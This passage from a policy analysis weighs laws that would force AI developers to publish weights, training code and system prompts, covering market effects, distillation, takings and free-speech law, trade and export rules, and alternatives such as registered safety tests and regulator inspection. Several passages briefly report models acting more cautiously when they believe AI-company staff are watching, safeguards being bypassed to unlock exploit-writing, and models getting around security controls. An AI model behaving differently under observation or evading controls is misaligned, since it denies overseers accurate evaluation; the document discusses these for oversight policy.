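The last method has become more common. 钛媒体's *免费的代价*, a Chinese trade article about three developers expanding abroad, describes open-source licences as becoming a way to charge. Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese developers may bill cloud platforms for hosting their models. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from Kimi K3. A law requiring developers to publish weights for unrestricted use would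 eliminate this income.

Such a law could also benefit cloud platforms at the expense of AI developers. Cloud platforms generally pay Chinese developers nothing for hosting their open-weight models, according to 虎嗅网. If American developers had to publish their weights too, much of their income would pass to the companies with the most data centres, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google own a large share of them. The market for access to models would be more competitive than it is now, but a start-up without its own chips would still have to rent them from one of a few large companies.

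Developers that publish their models' weights still attract investors. In September, investors valued OpenAI at 34 times its annual revenue and Anthropic at 21 times, compared with about 50 times for Moonshot and 163 times for DeepSeek. (The DeepSeek figure uses Rhodium's revenue estimate. Epoch AI's estimate is twice as high, which would halve the figure.) MiniMax spent two and a half times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, and Z.ai raised more than 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) by selling shares. But investors in these companies know that the developer can charge for its next model or keep it closed. Moonshot's shareholders are paying partly for that choice, which a publication requirement would remove.

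### What training code is worth to a rival

A law limited to source code would leave the weights private, so nobody else could immediately sell the developer's model. The law's effect on competition would depend on how much a rival could do with the training code.

The best recent evidence that algorithms contribute a great deal to models' capabilities comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) charts how well successive Claude models predicted text after their first stage of training. Developers had treated such figures as among their most sensitive secrets until OpenAI released its own two weeks earlier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan wrote that progress in algorithms had dominated the growth in models' capabilities over the past few years.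 Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. H.R. 8094 uses the same computing threshold, so a law that relied on this test alone would miss most of that year's Claude models.

A training run of that size, 10^26 operations, would take 69 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can manage. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, which many companies and governments could afford. They would find it harder to fund the years of experiments needed to learn how to spend that money well. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Published training code would let a rival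 skip many of the experiments.

How much work a rival could skip depends on what counts as training code. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and methods by a factor of 3.7. On these figures, a rival that got the training code but not the data would miss most of the improvement. If the law also covered the programs that select and clean the data, as the Open Source Initiative's definition does, the rival could rebuild much of the data from the same public web pages.

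Patel and Han's models used about a ten-millionth of the computing power of a run of 10^26 operations, and they point out that careful data selection may matter less for large models. Their experiment also stopped before reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent progress. Three Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025 were almost equally good at predicting text, but later training raised scores on Anthropic's internal capability index from 130 to about 140 from one model to the next (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. People wrote this software to produce the weights, so a court could well decide that "training code" includes it. A drafter who does not want to hand the environments to competitors should exclude them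 by name, but that would also hide the scoring rules, where an outsider would look for a harmful reward.

Publication would help some rivals more than others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements have little effect on small training runs and a large effect on big ones. In his invented example, a design saves a tenth of the effort at one scale and three quarters at a scale 100,000 times larger. If that pattern is typical, a start-up or a university could not use the most valuable parts of published training code. Supporters who want to end the dominance of a few firms would do better to ask for published weights, which small companies can use, or for public computing power.

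### Copying without publication

Rivals already copy closed models through distillation, which means training their own models on the closed models' answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project that shows this can take little material. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's models. Distillation is common and not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

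In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the developers had extracted billions of tokens from these models since late 2024, often through resellers that hid the developers' identities. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and had greatly reduced their costs and development time.

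Their account is not entirely reliable. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1, so either the list is wrong or it refers to later versions. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

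The dispute helps the supporters' case a little, because secrecy protects less income if rivals can nearly match a closed model by training on its answers. But distillation does not reproduce a model's full abilities, and a developer can fight it by closing suspicious accounts or, as the agencies recommend, quietly giving suspected copiers worse answers. The developer could do neither once the weights were public. A rival could then generate as many answers as its chips allowed and record the probability the model gave to every possible next word, which teaches the new model more than the words alone.

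As for reciprocity, the foreign companies most often accused of copying already publish weights that American companies use, but not their full training code and data. A law requiring only weights would therefore make American developers do what several Chinese developers already do voluntarily. If the law required training code, American developers would have to publish something no major rival does.

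### What could replace secrecy

A publication requirement could include an arrangement like the one for drug companies, letting everyone read the material but only the developer profit from it for a time. Existing law provides only part of this arrangement.

Copyright protects source code that people write, even after publication. It would bar a competitor from copying a developer's training program line by line, but it does not cover methods, so the competitor could read the program, learn how it works and write another. AI tools have made this quick. After Claude Code's source leaked, people used them to rewrite it within days. US copyright also requires a human author, so code written by an AI tool may be unprotected.

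The copyright position of weights is worse. A person chooses the data and settings, but a machine calculates the numbers, and 张 describes their copyright status as unsettled. This uncertainty could also weaken licences such as Kimi K3's. A company that signs an agreement with Moonshot is bound by it, but if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a company that got the file elsewhere without agreeing to any terms may not be.

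A patent can cover a specific technical improvement in how a model learns, but not abstract mathematics. In 2025 the US appeals court for patents ruled in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data was not enough to qualify. Google has held an American patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, since 2019, yet its competitors all use transformers. An application often takes two years or more, by which time the model is obsolete, and patents are hard to enforce because a developer can rarely see how a rival trains its models. Compulsory publication could also prevent developers from getting European patents, because most applications there fail if the inventor has already made the invention public. A law requiring publication would have to give developers time to file first.

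No legislature appears to have created an exclusivity right for AI models. A simple version would bar anyone but the developer from selling access to the weights, or to modified copies of them, for a fixed period after publication. Researchers could still test the model, and competitors could still train their own, just as drug exclusivity generally leaves rivals free to run their own trials.

The exclusivity period should be much shorter than the five years that a new drug ingredient gets. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and earns $150 million in its first month after running costs, and that its income falls by 10% each month as better models appear. After *n* months it has earned 1,500 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) million dollars, so it recovers the training cost in the eleventh month. If the developer lost all its income after four months, when comparable open models usually arrive, it would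 have earned $516 million, about half the cost. Two years would give it 92% of the model's lifetime income. Extending the period to five years would add little for the developer, and the public would wait three more years for the right to use a model that few people still wanted.

These figures are invented, and the right length depends mostly on how fast a model's income falls, which developers know but legislators don't. The calculation also covers only one successful model and leaves out the cost of failed experiments. A legislature would need confidential accounts from several developers to choose a period and to judge whether Qiu and colleagues' release cost was realistic.

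Enforcement would be harder than for drugs. The FDA can refuse to approve a copied pill, and pharmacies will not stock one without approval. No agency has to approve a copied model before people can use it. A developer could sue a cloud platform that openly sold its model during the exclusive period, and this would protect a good deal of income, because most customers rent access instead of running models themselves. It could do little about a company that used the weights privately or secretly learned from the training code, and even less about a company abroad. Drug makers can obtain patents in most countries under long-standing treaties, but an American exclusivity right for models would not apply in other countries, where the published files would still be available.

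## Clearing the legal obstacles

A developer ordered to publish its code would probably sue before the first deadline. In the United States, it could argue that the law takes its property without payment and forces it to speak. The law's drafters would also have to consider trade agreements that restrict demands for source code, and export controls that can forbid publishing it.

### Trade secrets as property

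The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, and the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that this can amount to a taking.

Before selling a pesticide, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which required submitting test data on health, safety and the environment. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to publish such data even if the company considered it a trade secret, and Monsanto sued. The Supreme Court decided the case by asking what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it submitted each batch of data.

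| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | The EPA would protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell its products. The Court added that the terms had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Supporters of a publication requirement can argue that if Congress announces the rule first, developers that release models afterwards have accepted it.

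But the 1978 law was narrower than a duty to publish code. It exempted manufacturing and quality-control processes, as the Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), and training code is the AI counterpart of those processes. In exchange, Congress also gave pesticide makers ten years' exclusive use of their data on new active ingredients and a right to payment from competitors that relied on certain other data. *Monsanto* is therefore good authority for publishing test evidence but much weaker authority for publishing training code.

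### The three Penn Central factors

To decide whether a regulation has gone so far that it takes property, courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). In that case the Supreme Court upheld the city's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The test has three factors:

1. whether the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably relied when investing;
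2. how much of the property's value the rule destroys;
3. the character of the government's action, including the public purpose it serves.

Two federal appeals courts have applied these factors to laws that exposed companies' secrets, with opposite results. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state a list of each brand's added ingredients, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it found that doing so could reduce health risks. The judges gave different reasons, but the lead opinion found that the companies had reasonably expected their recipes to stay secret, that publication would destroy the recipes' value as secrets, and that the state had shown too little benefit to health. It also rejected the argument that permission to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts was a fair exchange for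 the recipes.

The Oregon law in *Stolfi* requires drug companies to file reports explaining large price increases. The state normally posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld the law in August 2025. The judges reasoned that drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry and should expect disclosure rules, and that a company unwilling to risk its secrets could stop selling in Oregon. They also noted that the state might publish only part of a secret, leaving much of its value intact.

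Oregon had a considerable advantage in this case because the drug companies challenged the law on its face, before the state had published a single trade secret. They therefore had to show that every possible disclosure would be unconstitutional. A developer ordered to publish a particular set of weights could instead show the court the file, what it cost to produce and how much the company earned from it.

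The Supreme Court may settle the disagreement. The drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. One of their questions is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) quotes an estimate that the Court hears 70% to 75% of the cases in which it makes this request. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the Oregon law, and warns that upholding it would let governments demand almost any information consumers might find interesting. xAI has a stake in the case because a ruling for Oregon would help California defend its AI law, and it filed a brief supporting the drug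 companies.

### Future models and models already in use

If Congress passed a publication requirement in January 2027 for models whose training begins after January 2028, developers would know the terms before paying for training, much as Monsanto did after 1978. But the training code for a 2028 model may contain methods the developer invented in 2025. The developer could keep those methods secret only by leaving them out of the new model or not selling it in the United States. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit would probably treat this as a free choice, though one that followed the First Circuit might not.

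AI is also less regulated than drugs or pesticides. Nobody needs a federal licence to release a chatbot, so a developer can argue that it gets nothing from the government in return for its secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that justified taking part of a farmer's crop. The Ninth Circuit distinguished that case partly because drugs, unlike raisins, have a long history of safety regulation. A developer would say that its models, like raisins, lack such a history. A legislature would have a better answer if it had already created an approval system for models, or if the statute included a finding that models pose dangers similar to those of drugs.

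A law that also covered models already in use would be harder to defend, because developers released those models before the condition existed and could not have chosen to avoid it. The government never promised developers secrecy, as it did Monsanto for data submitted between 1972 and 1978. But Monsanto had already given the EPA its data, whereas frontier developers have kept their training code on their own servers.

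Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, sees the same weakness in a California law that reaches back to models released in 2022. He adds that xAI had little reason to assume that such a new industry would stay unregulated. That argument is persuasive for the short summary of training data that California requires, but few developers in 2022 could have foreseen an order to publish their weights. Later laws may even have strengthened their expectation of secrecy, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, both exempt trade secrets.

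A federal publication requirement might survive even if the government lost a takings case, with taxpayers compensating the developers. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block publication because the company could sue the government for compensation afterwards.

Delaying publication would reduce the cost. The hypothetical model in the discussion of exclusivity earns $1.5 billion over its life. Publishing its weights on the day of release would put all of that income at risk, while publishing them two years later would risk only about $120 million. Delay would save less for training code if the developer still used the same methods in newer models.

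### California's training-data law

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak, and courts apply it to companies. They use three levels of review, which LawAI, a legal research institute, describes in a commentary on AI transparency laws. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, courts use the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*, which requires the rule to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, applies to some required disclosures of plain, uncontroversial facts, such as warning labels.

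*X.AI v. Bonta* is the first major test of these rules on AI developers. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, requires generative AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, its quantity, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. There is no exemption for trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries, but xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

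xAI asked the district court to suspend the law while the case continued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused. On property, he accepted that details about data sets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's account of its own secrets too "generalized" and "abstract", as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports. This is an awkward requirement for a company that wants to reveal as little as possible, though courts can receive such details under seal.

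Bernal treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps people choose between products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length and shows that he was less certain than its headline suggests. He chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient one and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win under it, but that was not enough to suspend the law. He wrote that further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law demanded more than it needed to.

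He also rejected xAI's argument that the law was too vague. xAI had objected that the statute does not define "dataset", but it had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, and argued its case before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a ruling may leave the main constitutional questions open.

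### Why code and weights are a harder case than a summary

Even the defenders of AB 2013 distinguish it from a publication requirement. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, compares the law's training data summary with an ingredient label and stresses that the law does not make developers "reveal source code". Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief, which argues for relaxed review of laws that bring the public accurate information about commercial products. That description easily covers a summary of training data, but not a file of weights that lets anyone run the product.

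Under *Central Hudson*, the government would have to explain what the public gains from each part it wants published, and why requiring less would not be enough. That would be difficult for inference code and easier for training code. But the developer would reply that a written description of what it rewarded in training, or confidential inspection by a regulator, would serve the same purpose. These alternatives are probably the largest weakness in the government's free-speech argument.

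Courts may also treat code and weights differently under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody uses model weights, a list of several hundred billion numbers, that way, so a government could argue that an order to publish them regulates the transfer of a product and does not compel speech. Winning that argument would make the developer's property claim easier to understand, since the order would look more like a demand to hand over goods.

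System prompts create a legal problem because they often contain a company's views on what its model should say about politics, race or religion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and similar content. The law failed even though companies with no policy on a subject could have answered "not applicable", as pointed out by Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on speech in the Oregon drug case.

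A state could reply that a system prompt is part of the product, since the model receives it with every conversation, and that publishing the existing text does not require the company to express a new opinion. This distinction is reasonable but untested. A law requiring developers to explain why they wrote each instruction would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

Courts may also uphold some of a law's demands and suspend others. In a November 2026 ruling, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A publication requirement should therefore cover each part of the model in a separate clause and state that if a court strikes down one clause, the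 others remain in force. In the Oregon case, the two sides had argued about one subsection, but the district judge declared the whole reporting requirement invalid because he thought the state had waited too long to raise the possibility of separating that subsection from the rest.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars member countries from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person of another member country, or to any algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. An exception lets a regulator or court obtain the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

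The clause protects only foreign owners. If Congress made OpenAI publish its code, OpenAI could not complain under the agreement, because it is an American company. But Canada could object if the same law applied to Cohere, a developer based in Toronto. Cohere could not enforce the clause in an American court, so Canada would have to start a dispute between governments, which could end in trade penalties. Likewise, the United States could object to a Canadian law that forced American developers to publish.

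Similar clauses appear in the 2019 digital trade agreement between the US and Japan, the EU's trade agreement with the UK, and the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the UK. The details differ; the CPTPP clause, for example, covers only mass-market software and does not mention algorithms. None of these clauses was written with model weights in mind, and USMCA defines "algorithm" but not "source code". A government could argue that weights are neither, because they are numbers calculated by a machine.

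Critics say the clauses could obstruct oversight of AI. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in a 2021 study for German consumer organisations that such a clause could restrict outside audits of AI systems. In October 2023 the US itself withdrew its support for source-code rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies. Business groups protested. Defenders of the clauses point to the exception for investigations.

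The exception answers part of the criticism, because it lets a regulator demand the code if it suspects that a model discriminates against borrowers. It is less clear that the regulator could demand code from every developer before release, without suspecting any of them, or pass it to independent researchers. A publication requirement is much harder to defend under the text, because giving code to everyone is incompatible with safeguards against disclosure. A government that wanted one would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health, and show that a less restrictive rule would not work.

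The USMCA clause may change. The agreement's first joint review was scheduled for 1 July 2026. The three countries can agree to extend it for another 16 years. Otherwise they must review it annually, and it expires in 2036. A drafter should check the outcome of the latest review before relying on the current wording. A government that wants a publication requirement could use these reviews to ask for an exception.

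### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, reportedly unlocking abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

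Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the directive after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Ending the order did not settle whether the department had the power to impose it. The letter cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found the use of both unprecedented. In three opinions published from 2009 to 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

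These doubts would not help a developer that had to publish its weights, because they mostly concern customers who send questions to a model on an American server. Someone who downloads the weights receives the technology itself, which is a much more familiar subject for export control.

A publication requirement can usually coexist with American export rules, which generally do not cover software that is freely available to the public. Developers of open-weight models depend on this. The two conflict when the government singles out a model. If a law had required Anthropic to publish the weights of Fable 5 on the day of its release, the June order would have come too late to keep them from anyone. If the order had come first, Anthropic would have had to break one or the other.

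Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a state could not enforce a publication requirement that conflicted with federal law. If the requirement were federal, Congress could resolve the conflict by stating which law prevails. Otherwise a developer would have to guess which law to obey and could be penalized for breaking the other.

### Drafting choices that lower the risk

The legal risk differs greatly between parts of a model. The ratings below are a judgement based on these cases and agreements, few of which concern AI.

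| Part | Taking of property | Compelled speech | Trade agreements | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High | Unclear whether they are speech | Unclear whether they are source code | High for the most capable models |
| Training code | High | High | High for foreign developers | Some |
| Inference code | Some | High, since the public gains little | High for foreign developers | Low |
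| System prompt | Low | Some, if it expresses opinions | Low | Low |
| Summary of training data | Low | Some, pending *X.AI v. Bonta* | Low | Low |

A legislature that still wants training code or weights published can best protect the law by applying it only to models whose training begins at least a year after it passes. If regulators collect any of this material in the meantime, the statute should state that it may later be published. A promise of secrecy during that year would recreate the conditions under which Monsanto won its case. The drawbacks are that the models people use today would remain closed, and some companies might rush to start training before the deadline.

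The statute should also record, with evidence, why the public needs each part of what developers must publish. Massachusetts lost partly because it could not show enough benefit from its ingredient lists. A clause on training code could cite the need to find harmful rewards, and limit publication to the code and settings that determine the rewards. Supporters of full publication would give up much of what they want, but developers could claim less compensation and courts would have fewer reasons to call the law excessive.

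The simplest option is to exempt developers in countries whose trade agreements cover source code, but then a Canadian company could sell a closed model in the US while its American competitors could not. Applying the law to all developers would be fairer but would invite a trade dispute. A law limited to weights and system prompts has a reasonable chance of avoiding the agreements' source-code clauses, although weights raise the greatest difficulties under the other headings.

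To resolve the export conflict, the law needs a clause that suspends the duty to publish while a federal order restricts the model. Officials should have a fixed period before publication to object, so that they do not discover a danger after the files are public. A suspension should expire unless officials renew it with written reasons, which a court could review in private if necessary. The Commerce Department did not publish its June order, and Just Security describes speculation that the government had targeted Anthropic because of an earlier dispute. Without a time limit and a duty to give reasons, officials could use the clause to excuse a favoured company from publishing, or to keep a critic's model off the market.

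## Choosing a narrower rule

Supporters of publication mainly want outsiders to be able to find out what a model does and how its developer made it. A legislature can achieve part of that without requiring developers to publish everything at release. It could require them to publish their test results, show their code to officials, admit auditors, release a smaller version of the model, or publish the deployed model after a delay.

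### Publishing the test evidence

The rule closest to drug law would let developers keep their code secret but require them to make their safety tests public. Under a complete version, a developer would register each important safety test before running it and state what result would count as a failure. It would report the results of every registered test when it released the model, and tell the public about serious incidents after that.

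Registration guards against selective reporting. Suppose a developer uses five sets of prompts to test whether a model will help with a dangerous task, and each set independently has a 30% chance of making the model look safe. The chance that at least one set makes it look safe is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. A developer that published only one such result would mislead readers without writing anything false. If the test plan were publicly registered, as it is for drug trials, readers would know that four results were missing.

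Existing rules cover part of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws, while the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The table draws largely on CSIS's comparison.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under the main duties | Over 10^26 training operations, from a developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue | The same | At least 10^25 operations, or any model the EU's AI Office designates |
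| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, at least in summary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used any | The same | Required, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts |
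| Advance registration of each test | No | No | No |

SB 53 also makes large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new model. But the company chooses what to include in the summary, and none of the three appears to require a developer to report every test it ran.

Incident reports go to officials, and California will publish only an anonymised annual summary of them. As signed in 2025, SB 53 also treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. OpenAI has since asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

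The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), defends the law's basic design. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report concedes that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

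Redaction is a weakness of any such rule. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analysed a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Under it, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to withhold, for reasons "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The proposed annual audit would not help, because it would check whether the company had followed its framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan recommends a fixed list of contents, a set schedule, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and an unredacted copy for a regulator. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years but does not require them to file it. Khan's recommendations would be easy to add to either state law or to H.R. 8094.

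A registry of models would be a natural place to add test plans. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed national databases in which developers would record each frontier model before deployment, with its size, training data, computing power and test results. Developers would confirm or update the entries twice a year, and businesses could use only registered models. But this registry would record finished models, so a company could still leave out a test that went badly. The government would also keep much of the information confidential.

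Developers would object that they test constantly, and that a public plan would reveal unreleased products and give away test questions. To solve both problems, the duty could cover only the tests a company uses to decide whether to release a model, and the regulator could keep the plans sealed until the release.

However, registration can't make a poor test informative. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think the user is. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked for an AI company. A company's own staff may therefore see a slightly safer model than the public does, which is a reason to have outsiders repeat the most important tests.

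Publishing a bad result also does not stop a company from releasing the model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in arguing that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal safety standards (ARI, 2026). That is a fair criticism of disclosure as a complete safety policy, but it applies at least as strongly to publishing source code.

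### Showing the code to a regulator

If officials could read the training code, they could look for harmful rewards without revealing the developer's methods to its rivals. The EU's AI Act already contains two such powers.

Article 74 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A national authority can obtain the source code if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and has already tried testing and the company's documents and found them insufficient.

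Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model when it cannot tell from the developer's documents whether the model complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code, and to ask only for what they strictly need.

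The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have publicly demanded any developer's source code. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much its staff would learn from frontier training code, or how well they would protect it.

American legislators have put more emphasis on testing models than on reading code. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Three federal proposals would go further, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ over who would evaluate them:

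- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet standards set by the government.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations for the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

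The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when its Republican sponsor said it focused on transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Its one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

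Government evaluators would best serve the purpose of a publication requirement, because they would have no client to please and could study a model while the company was still developing it. But they would start late. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and developers may have replaced today's models several times by then. If drafters want evaluators to read the training code, the statute should say so, because a right to test a model does not clearly include a right to read its code.

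Any such scheme depends on staff. OpenAI's June framework would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the company could release it if the evaluation ran past a deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. She adds that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Hashim (2026) criticized Anthropic's own draft bill more harshly in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

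Even with enough staff, confidential inspection leaves the public dependent on the regulator, as airline passengers were on the FAA before the 737 MAX crashes. A central collection of every developer's training code would also attract spies. Officials can reduce that danger by reading the code on the developer's machines and taking away only their notes. They can make the system more accountable by publishing what they examined and concluded.

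A variant sometimes called "regulated source" would share code more widely, but still not with everyone. An official body would set standards for AI developers, and those that met them would have to share code and know-how with one another. This would reduce the reward for racing ahead, because rivals would soon have the same methods. But a secret is harder to keep when more organisations hold it, as the leak of LLaMA's weights showed. The body would also decide who could compete, so fewer organisations might control AI than do now. Supporters cite international nuclear inspection as a precedent, but nuclear inspectors check facilities and materials rather than giving one company's designs to another.

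### Letting auditors work inside the company

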